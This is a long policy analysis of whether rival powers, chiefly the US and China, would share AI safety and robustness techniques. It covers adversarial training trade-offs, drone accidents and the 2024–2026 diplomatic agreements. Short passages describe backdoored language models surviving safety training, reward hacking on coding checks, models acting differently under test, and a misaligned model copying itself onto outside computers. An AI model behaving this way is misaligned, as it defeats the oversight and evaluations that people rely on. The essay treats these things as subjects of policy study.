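In 1991 a software timing error caused an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. CNAS, an American think tank, cites both cases to show why reliability has long worried the Pentagon. No opponent set out to cause these failures, so they were accidents. But Iraq was fighting the United States both times and had no reason to want the faults repaired.

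Rivals share an interest in preventing an accident only if it would hurt them both. In the payoff model, a fault in B's system has the same effect whether a snowstorm or a saboteur sets it off. A therefore wants B's missile warning fixed but mostly doesn't want B's target recognition fixed, whether the failure would come from an accident or an attack.

Some accidents do cross borders. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, lists pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation as things that one country might release by accident and that might harm another. Danzig argues more broadly that military superiority doesn't provide security against such accidents, because deterrence can discourage attacks but not mistakes, and because inventions spread quickly to countries that spend less on safety than the United States does. He concludes that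 Washington has to work with its opponents to help them control their own technology, which he calls the most demanding of his recommendations.

Drones in disputed waters are another example. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, points out that a human crew can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a drone does what it is programmed to do. Current models follow vague instructions far better than those of 2021. But if a Chinese drone fires on an American ship, the Americans still can't tell whether Beijing wanted it to, even if the drone worked as its designers intended. Making the drone harder to fool wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

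Rules of behaviour might prevent accidents without making either side's drones better at fighting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other at sea, and Horowitz and Scharre suggest something similar for autonomous craft. Each side could see whether the other's drones kept their distance without inspecting any code. Such rules have limits, though. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, and incidents have continued.

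### Would safer AI make a rival stronger?

*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (Imbrie and Kania, 2019) states the main objection to helping a rival with AI safety. Collaboration could reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation, but by making machine learning more reliable, it could also let competitors field military AI "more quickly and effectively". Horowitz and Scharre concede that their own proposals carry the same risk, since adversaries might end up with better weapons if the United States persuaded other countries to test their AI more thoroughly. They suggest describing the testing process without the technical details, much as the US military promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps the reviews private.

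RAND describes three ways in which safety research can also advance AI capabilities. Some techniques serve both purposes directly. Training a model on human ratings, for instance, can make it follow whatever values the raters prefer, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. Other techniques can be repurposed, as when a developer uses a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Basic research may also have unexpected uses. Research into how AI models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

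RAND also compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. The worry about Pakistan's locks was of this kind. Whether help backfires depends on how much more B uses the system afterwards. Suppose B's drones fly $N$ patrols a year near A's ships, each with a chance $f$ of an incident that endangers A. The expected number of incidents is

$$N \times f$$

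If B flies 1,000 drone patrols a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, A can expect one incident a year. If A's help cuts the chance to one in 5,000 and B flies no more patrols, A can expect one every five years. But if the safer drones lead B to fly 10,000 patrols a year, A can expect two incidents a year. The help reduces incidents only if B flies fewer than 5,000 patrols a year. Even then, B's drones would be more reliable in a war, and A would have to count that as a loss.

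The answer depends on whether B was holding its AI back because it was unsafe. Imbrie and Kania left open how much safety affects different countries' decisions to field weapons. Hegseth's instruction to treat delay as more dangerous than imperfect alignment suggests that the Pentagon would field many systems despite safety problems. A Chinese official who helped make those systems safer would therefore prevent accidents without causing many extra deployments. There is too little public evidence on the PLA to say whether the same would be true if an American official helped make its systems safer. Horowitz and Scharre think fear of falling behind can push any military to cut testing short, especially just before or during a war.

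A's help may also matter less than the objection implies, because B's engineers will probably discover most of it themselves. RAND accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could be important if AI is advancing quickly. Those months would also be valuable for preventing accidents, since nobody has much experience with newly fielded systems. American officers are unlikely to weigh the two effects evenly, however. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* observes that militaries tend to judge each other by the worst case, so the officers would picture the improved software in B's best weapons.

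### Does hardening a model prevent accidents?

A government could avoid much of this difficulty if it could share techniques that prevent accidents without helping its rival resist attack. Computer scientists have tested how closely accident prevention and resistance to attack are related, mostly with image classifiers.

Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues made the case for a close link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Suppose that random noise of size $\sigma$ in every pixel makes a classifier fail with probability $\mu$. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near the image, the smallest change that produces a wrong answer has length

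$$d = \sigma z$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal random variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of 1%, $z$ is about 2.3. In an image made of 150,000 colour values, a typical pattern of random noise has a length of about $387\sigma$. An opponent who chooses the direction can therefore succeed with a change less than a hundredth as large as the noise. A model that fails occasionally in random noise will nearly always be easy to attack, and the only way to push the boundary further from the image is to reduce both problems.

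But they shrink at very different rates. If engineers cut the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, $z$ rises only from 2.3 to 4.8. The model then fails by chance 10,000 times less often, but an attacker needs a change only about twice as large. If this held for all accidents, A could help B prevent nearly all of them and still fool B's drones with slightly bolder camouflage. Sharing in the other direction would be less comfortable, because a method that doubled the distance an attacker has to cover would also remove almost all the chance failures.

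But most real accidents don't resemble random noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, or training on noisy images, made classifiers better at recognizing many kinds of damaged images but worse at recognizing images with fog or low contrast. A year later, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Techniques that helped against artificial changes, including adversarial training, did little for photographs that differed from the training set in natural ways, such as pictures from a new source. Only training on larger and more varied sets of images seemed to help much.

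### When a hardened model relies on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that hardening can make some accidents more likely. With some funding from GARD, DARPA's open robustness programme, they tested 20 classifiers trained against attacks of various strengths. These models lost about the same share of their accuracy as ordinary ones on pictures blurred or damaged by a computer, but a larger share on photographs of household objects in unusual places and at unusual angles.

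This is because hardened models rely more on *spurious features*, clues that usually accompany an object without being part of it. Suppose a recogniser takes one reading of a vehicle's shape and another of its surroundings. In the training photographs trucks usually stand on roads, so both readings are 1 for a truck. The recogniser multiplies them by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. A truck scores 1 whether the recogniser uses only the shape (weights of 1 and 0) or relies equally on both (0.5 and 0.5).

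An attacker with a fixed total budget $\epsilon$ to spread over the two readings can lower the score by at most

$$\epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$$

This is $\epsilon$ if the recogniser uses only the shape, but about $0.71\epsilon$ if it uses both. Adversarial training therefore favours the recogniser that uses both. But when the army moves to a forest and the surroundings reading falls to −1, that recogniser gives a truck a score of 0 and can't identify it, while the one that uses only the shape still works.

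The result changes if the attacker can move each reading by up to $\epsilon$, as in the standard image test. The largest drop is then

$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

which is $\epsilon$ for both recognisers, so the background offers no extra protection. It does if its signal is stronger than the shape's. If the surroundings reading for a truck is 3 instead of 1, a weight of one third is enough to give a score of 1, and the attacker can lower it by only a third of $\epsilon$.

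The experiments broadly matched this reasoning. In one test, Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds. When the backgrounds changed from ones typical of the object to random ones, an ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while a network of the same design trained against strong total-budget attacks lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten models trained against total-budget attacks depended on backgrounds more than ordinary models did, compared with five of the ten trained against attacks that capped each pixel's change.

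They also looked at the reverse effect by giving each image in a set of small photographs a faint red or green tint that usually went with its category. The more reliable the tint, the better the classifiers did under attack, as long as the tint went with the same categories in the test. An engineer who removed such a clue to prevent accidents in new surroundings might therefore make the model slightly easier to attack.

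More recent work suggests that the trade-off is real but not universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when the trade-off should appear in simple classifiers and tested the theory on artificial data with two features. If a misleading clue was right only moderately often in training, hardening against attacks with a cap on each change could make the model more accurate after the clue stopped working. If the clue was nearly always right, this hardening helped only when the true feature was easier to learn than the clue. Hardening against attacks with a cap on the total change generally didn't help. Nobody has measured which of these cases military imagery resembles. Photographs of Chinese launchers taken at the same few training grounds could easily contain clues that are nearly always right.

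Results on real data also vary. A survey, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), cites a finding that adversarial training can make models worse on some unfamiliar data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that it helped models trained on recordings aimed at one bird to identify birds in the general noise of a forest. It might also help with sonar, which has to pick one source out of a noisy background too, but that is a guess.

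Engineers can harden a model against accidents directly. In the formula for adversarial training, the set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible changes can contain weather instead of tampering. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that first learns how snow or haze alters a picture and then trains a classifier on the worst versions it can produce. In one experiment, the classifiers were trained on images of street signs only in clear conditions or at the mildest of five levels of bad weather, and their lead over ordinary classifiers grew as the test conditions became harsher. The survey describes a related method that trains against the worst changes in an image's style and appearance.

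What B's drones are trained to withstand matters to A. If A gives B ordinary adversarial training, the drones may resist A's attacks better and still misfire in unfamiliar terrain. Training against weather such as snow would do more to prevent accidents and less to defeat A's camouflage. It would still do A some harm, because smoke from a generator looks a lot like haze, and drones trained on haze might see through both.

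### Tampering and misalignment

For language-model agents, accident prevention and adversarial robustness overlap mainly in the tools for detecting and containing a bad model. CNAS's 2026 paper on alignment compares a model that an opponent has compromised with one that has learned the wrong goal by itself. Many of the same tools detect and contain both, and the two may behave alike in practice.

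In one experiment, a program learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right. Nobody had tampered with the program, but it had a hidden fault that appeared only when conditions changed. A backdoor is a similar fault, except that somebody chose the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in language models and found that the models passed standard safety evaluations and that the hidden behaviour survived safety training, including adversarial training.

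CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team does whatever a misaligned model could do, such as sending emails or changing code, to see whether the safeguards would stop it. It also wants agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. Both measures would work about as well against a model poisoned by a Chinese spy. If A taught B to use them, A could no longer use any backdoors it had planted in B's models. That loss might be worth accepting, because if B's model were misaligned and had hacking skills, it could copy itself onto outside computers, possibly in A's territory.

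The overlap isn't complete. Misalignment can arise in training without any adversary, and may get worse as models become more capable. If developers reward a coding model for passing automatic checks, it may learn to cheat on them. Developers can prevent this by correcting the reward, but they need a separate measure, such as vetting the people who supply the training data, to guard against spies.

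### Sorting the techniques

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible areas of cooperation by whether they could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Complex nuclear locks raised at least the last two concerns. The table uses similar questions to sort techniques for AI. The sorting is rough, and where a technique belongs may depend on the weapon.

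| Technique in B's hands | Effect on accidents | Effect on A's attacks | Cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly prevents accidents** | | | |
| Codes that authorise firing | Stop unauthorised use | Little | Low, unless B keeps more weapons ready |
| Rules for drones near foreign forces | Prevent clashes | None | Low |
| Rewards that don't teach cheating | Reduce misalignment | Little | B's AI becomes more useful |
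| Training on bad weather and varied surroundings | Fewer failures in new conditions | Weakens smoke and similar tricks | Moderate |
| **Mainly resists attack** | | | |
| Adversarial training against small changes | Mixed | Weakens evasion | High in target recognition |
| Training on A's decoys and camouflage | Little | Defeats known disguises | High |
| Vetting of data suppliers | Some, by removing bad data | Hinders poisoning | A loses a way into B's models |
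| **Does both** | | | |
| Testing by a hostile team | Finds chance failures too | Finds weaknesses before A uses them | High if B shares the skills with its drone units |
| Tools that detect hidden faults | Find misalignment | Find backdoors | A loses planted backdoors |
| Independent sensors | Catch single errors | Force A to fool several sensors, or only one | Depends on the rule for combining them |

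The way a drone combines its sensors can affect both how often it makes mistakes and how easily an enemy can hide targets from it. Suppose B's drone has a camera and a radar whose errors are independent. Each reports a truck that isn't there 1% of the time and misses a real truck 10% of the time. If B lets the drone fire only when both report a truck, its mistaken reports fall to one in 10,000, but it misses 19% of real trucks, and A can hide a truck by fooling either sensor. If B lets the drone fire when either sensor reports a truck, it misses only 1% of real trucks, and A has to fool both sensors to hide one, but its mistaken reports rise to about 2%.

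A should be glad to recommend the first rule. Like a nuclear lock, it restrains a weapon when there is doubt, without making the weapon better at finding targets. A can also easily explain such rules without revealing anything about its own systems.

B has less reason to accept the advice. Leaders wanted locks on nuclear weapons because they feared losing control of them, and they could tolerate a small risk that a weapon wouldn't work. A government might accept a similar restraint in missile warning, particularly if its forces could survive a first strike. A wartime drone commander would probably refuse a rule that nearly doubled the number of trucks his drones missed.

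## What US–China cooperation on AI safety covers and what it leaves out

If rival militaries compete over robustness but both want to prevent accidents, we would expect agreements between the United States and China to address accidents and omit robustness. Most of what the two governments have agreed since 2024 fits that prediction. But the agreements also contain hardly any technical measures against accidents, so the omission of robustness is weaker evidence that the two militaries compete over it.

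### What the governments have agreed

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI. That November, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had resisted a public declaration until then, whereas the Biden administration had already forbidden the use of AI to get around US launch procedures. The agreement therefore added little to existing US policy.

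Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. GZERO Media describes a much narrower rule, which covers only who makes nuclear decisions. Under that rule, AI could still sort the satellite images that reach a president, who might then make a decision based on forged evidence.

Formal talks then stopped until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after the visit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

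Both governments published texts after Xi's visit to Washington in September. In the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House wording, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical. Neither passage defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but the Chinese text doesn't mention AI in connection with it.

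Bessent set out an agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the US and China to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

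In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he doesn't mention military action. The military part of the understanding therefore rests on an American official's description. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

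Bessent described the understanding in two ways. In the broad version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the narrow one they only have to take part in launching a "major military operation". A drone that fired on a patrol boat without human involvement would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. A person who approved a list of a hundred targets in a minute could also count as "involved".

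Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks describes the exchange officials had planned for November, so it is unclear whether the officials shared any testing practices.

| Date | Agreed or planned | Who has described it | Bearing on accidents | Bearing on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | Both governments | An AI can't launch by mistake | Less damage if somebody fools the AI |
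| May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | Beijing formally, Bessent in remarks | Unspecified | Perhaps safeguards against misuse |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Warnings of accidents | Warnings that somebody has fooled a system |
| 10 November 2026 | Exchange of testing practices | Bessent | Tests for dangerous failures | Tests may include attacks |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans involved in major military action | Bessent, while Beijing mentions only human control in general | Fewer mistaken attacks | Little |

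### Where robustness comes in

Bessent's agenda comes closest to covering robustness, although he didn't use the word. Developers who test a model before release usually check whether people can jailbreak or hijack it, and CAISI does too. An exchange of testing practices could therefore include methods for attacking civilian models, or it could be limited to other subjects, such as whether a model invents facts.

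The incident channel touches robustness in a less obvious way. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that one country might take a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Qi therefore wants a channel that helps officials find out whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leaves the question of blame for later. He suggests that they quickly exchange a few facts:

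- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident they are about who caused it
- any signs of spoofing
- what they have done to contain it

If a terrorist group fed false position data to a Chinese drone and the drone then fired near an American destroyer, Beijing would want Washington to know that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the US Navy would also learn from Beijing's message that somebody had found a way to fool the drone. Beijing would probably send the message anyway, because a clash with the United States could do far more harm than revealing one weakness in one type of drone. If the drone had strayed without the Americans noticing, Beijing would be more tempted to keep quiet. Qi's short list reduces this problem, since a government can report signs of spoofing without explaining the method, but the list can't stop a government from blaming spoofing for something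 it did on purpose.

The published agreements don't cover exchanging attacks or defences, or testing military AI, and they contain nothing like the nuclear locks. The governments have promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved, but not to show each other how to build a safer system of any kind.

### Other reasons for the silence

Even governments that regarded robustness as a shared good might have left it out of their cooperation on AI safety, because a government that denies its rival the hardware for advanced AI is unlikely to offer help with the software. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that remained.

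The wish to lead in AI also limits cooperation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that in Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps says that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

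Asia Society argues that the governments' capacity to organise talks may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, because so many agencies have overlapping responsibilities. The Treasury Secretary has been the main American spokesman on the dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit, but trade negotiators are unlikely to be the right people to discuss drone software.

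With so many other explanations, the omission should change our minds only slightly. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that military competition over robustness is enough by itself to keep it out of the talks. If it is, the chance that the agreements omit robustness might be 95%. If it isn't, distrust and the other obstacles might still make the chance 80%. Learning that the agreements omit robustness then raises our confidence from 50% to

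$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

Comparing topics within the dialogue would be a better test. Distrust and chip controls affect every topic, so they don't easily explain why the governments include one and exclude another. The governments did include an incident channel, but it requires unusually little disclosure, since neither side has to explain how its systems work until something goes wrong. If they later exchange detailed techniques for preventing accidents but still refuse to discuss robustness, the competitive explanation will look much stronger.

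### The risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to judge proposals that the governments haven't yet adopted. They identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical safety research:

- **Advancing AI everywhere.** Work on safety may also make models more capable, or easier to put to use, in ways that turn out to be dangerous.
- **Helping the rival more.** The country in the lead may give away more than it gets back.
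- **Exposing secrets.** A joint study of how AI could attack power grids, for example, might require each side to describe its own grid.
- **Opening the way to harm.** A partner might plant a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They rate these risks in four areas of research. *Verification* means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. *Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting incidents. *Infrastructure* covers shared software and computers, and *evaluations* are tests of how capable or safe a model is.

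| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens the way to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

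"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are less challenging to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't advise against working on the latter two. Many of its low risk ratings assume that the partners will avoid sensitive topics. For example, testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires expert knowledge that governments guard, while testing for biased answers does not.

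Robustness isn't one of the paper's areas for cooperation. It comes up under infrastructure, where the paper calls the alignment and robustness of current models "fragile" and notes that people can still jailbreak them. The paper therefore calls for better ways to evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI models, and says rivals could work on these with less risk than on evaluating the models themselves. That seems reasonable for a chatbot's filters, but a monitor that detects when an agent has been hijacked would be just as useful to an army.

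Robustness raises all four risks to some degree. Companies will trust an agent with more tasks if outsiders can't hijack it, so better defences may spread AI faster without making it more capable. This matters less for image classifiers, since hardening usually makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Which side would gain more from an exchange depends on the subject. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the swarm of attacking agents far better than the leading Chinese open-weight models did, so the United States would probably give more than it received in an exchange on defending agents. An exchange on attacking and defending image classifiers might be more even, because Chinese universities publish a great deal of research on it. A deal that covered both subjects might be easier to balance than one on agents alone.

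A partner could also do harm by planting a backdoor in a hardened model or adding poisoned images to a shared training set. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools entirely in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. Open development would protect shared code better than shared models, because a backdoor is much harder to see in a model's parameters than in code.

The table below applies the four risks to proposals about robustness. Bucknall and colleagues didn't rate these proposals, and they rated none of their own areas above "moderate".

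| Proposal | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens the way to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary and test standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Defences for civilian models | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Joint basic research | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Results on military systems | Minimal | High | High | Moderate |

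### A common vocabulary and shared tests

The two governments haven't settled on a name for the technology. The White House said in September that they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The word "safety" is a more serious problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. CSET observes that China's approach to AI safety also covers threats to social stability, which American engineers wouldn't usually include.

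Support for this kind of work is broad. Xiao calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow topics, including terminology and technical exchanges on safety evaluation. CSET recommended starting with common definitions and then moving to shared testing methods. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at an October discussion that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

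A useful standard for robustness would have to specify what the attacker can do. For example, the attacker might be allowed to send the model 10,000 queries and alter one document that it reads, but not to see its parameters. American and Chinese laboratories could then compare results on public models without mentioning weapons. The incident channel also needs agreed terms, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an "AI incident". Without one, one side might report every hijacked chatbot while the other reported only events as serious as a missile launch.

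Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanges on testing but warns that China wouldn't accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". NIST's taxonomy of attacks is the obvious starting point for a common vocabulary, but Beijing may object to it just because it is American. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries do use standards bodies to advance their own interests, citing telecommunications standards that favour Chinese companies, though they regard such abuses as exceptions.

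Chinese engineers could also use a shared test to improve their drones. But they already have RobustBench and many other public tests, so the United States would lose very little by sharing one. The more serious weakness of the proposal is that better definitions don't make any system harder to fool.

### Defences for civilian models

Several officials and scholars on both sides want to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made the same case before the May summit, arguing that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Cai proposes that the two countries exchange methods for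 red-teaming, evaluating models and detecting deepfakes, if both contribute.

The United States may have more to gain from better Chinese safeguards than from further improvements to its own. In CAISI's 2025 test with a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A criminal who could use either would choose DeepSeek. Cutting the American figure to zero would leave that criminal's success rate at 94%, while bringing DeepSeek to the current American level would lower it to 8%.

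This comparison ignores differences in how capable the models are when they don't refuse a request, but those differences have shrunk. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence found in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmarks, down from 15% earlier in the year. Criminals therefore sacrifice less capability than before by choosing a Chinese model. Better safeguards would help mainly when people use a model through its developer's service, and much less when they download it.

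Bessent, by contrast, said after Shenzhen that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. That lead might help defenders find software flaws first, but it wouldn't make a Chinese model refuse a criminal's request.

Cai, by contrast, worries that Washington will use AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. If American negotiators asked Chinese companies to stop publishing their models' parameters, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the aim was to hold back competitors.

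Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, proposes starting with "selective sharing", which would avoid some of these arguments. The two sides would first discuss limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more as they go. They wouldn't have to agree in advance on everything that each must disclose.

### Joint basic research

Qi wants both governments to permit and promote joint research by universities and think tanks. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, said at the October discussion that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to limits. He mentioned models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and the secure "sandboxes" in which researchers try out dangerous models.

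Advocates of joint research tend to choose topics that concern accidents rather than attacks. CSET's list for unofficial dialogues includes *reward hacking*, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, and "robustness to shifts in context", which concerns distribution shift. The list doesn't include adversarial attacks. This suggests that even supporters of cooperation see changed conditions as an easier subject than attacks, although they may just have started with what they thought most urgent.

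Much of this discussion takes place in *Track II* dialogues, meetings of scholars and former officials who don't speak for their governments. One such group met in Beijing in October 2025 for four days of off-the-record talks about AI, semiconductors and other digital issues, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Another dialogue, between Western and Chinese academics, recommended research on verification.

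Verification research might help with missile warning, where each side wants evidence that the other's system is hard to fool. One branch, *verifiable audits*, aims to let outsiders confirm reported test results. With suitable cryptography, such an audit might let China show that its warning software had passed an agreed test without handing over the software. But a partner could hide a backdoor in the checking tool to fake a pass, and the test would cover only attacks that somebody had thought of. Engineers would prefer a mathematical proof that the system meets a specification, but Bucknall and colleagues call such methods "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex agents.

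Qi says unofficial dialogues have affected policy. In May, Xiao proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and a mechanism for communicating about incidents. By November the governments had agreed on an incident channel, and Bessent expected an exchange on testing. Both ideas were already common, so this doesn't show that Xiao's proposal influenced anyone. CSET complained that no single American office seemed to track unofficial meetings, which would make it hard for officials to use what participants learned. Chan thinks an official dialogue matters because it shows that Beijing's leaders approve.

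The new American limits on research partnerships make joint work harder to arrange. Researchers in both countries already publish their general methods, so a joint laboratory would mostly add the practical know-how that papers leave out. A more basic objection is that this know-how is what a security official would least like a rival to acquire. Partners could reduce the risk by choosing civilian problems, such as medical scans, but a good method for hardening a medical classifier may also work on one that recognises tanks.

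### Results from military systems

Some scholars hope that cooperation will eventually extend to the armed forces. Qi suggests "limited and localized sharing" of testing and validation practices and some information about the safety of algorithms. CSET thought civilian discussions about testing could lead to talks between militaries. Neither proposes sharing the results of weapons tests. An army can explain that it tests its drones in fog, at night and against decoys without revealing which decoys fooled them.

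Suppose that they did exchange results. Each side might learn of weaknesses that its own systems share and repair them, which would raise its robustness by $g$. It would also have shown its rival where to attack, which would lower its robustness by $l$. As in the earlier model, the effects on the military balance cancel if both sides gain and lose equally. What remains for each is

$$(g - l)(sH + c)$$

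In target recognition, $l$ is probably larger than $g$. If B reports that its drones miss trucks under a certain net, A learns exactly what to put on its trucks, but A's engineers benefit only if their own drones have the same problem. With $g = 0.02$, $l = 0.05$ and the earlier values of $sH = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, each side loses 0.045. Both would have done better to keep their results secret, even if neither had cheated.

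Missile warning is different because A doesn't want to cause false alarms in B's system. If the results stay between the two governments, $l$ may be close to zero. With $g = 0.02$ and $sH = 100$, each side gains about 2. But the large $sH$ also makes a leak very harmful. If a third party stole the results and $l$ rose to 0.05, each side would lose about 3. If the same radars guided B's air defences, A might also use the results against B in a conventional war.

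The two sides would also have trouble believing each other. B might report excellent results to discourage an attack, or hide its worst failures out of embarrassment. Checking the reports would mean letting A's inspectors near the system, where they would learn more than the reports contained. Qi himself doubts that either government will make concessions on military advantage, and warns that recognising a common risk may not be enough to overcome suspicion.

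Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, has a narrower idea that might avoid most of these problems. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to build on their 2024 statement by agreeing on red lines and more detailed ways to assess and control the risks. A red line could, for example, forbid any system from raising a nuclear alarm based on a single sensor. Each government could tell the other that it followed this rule without disclosing how its sensors had performed.
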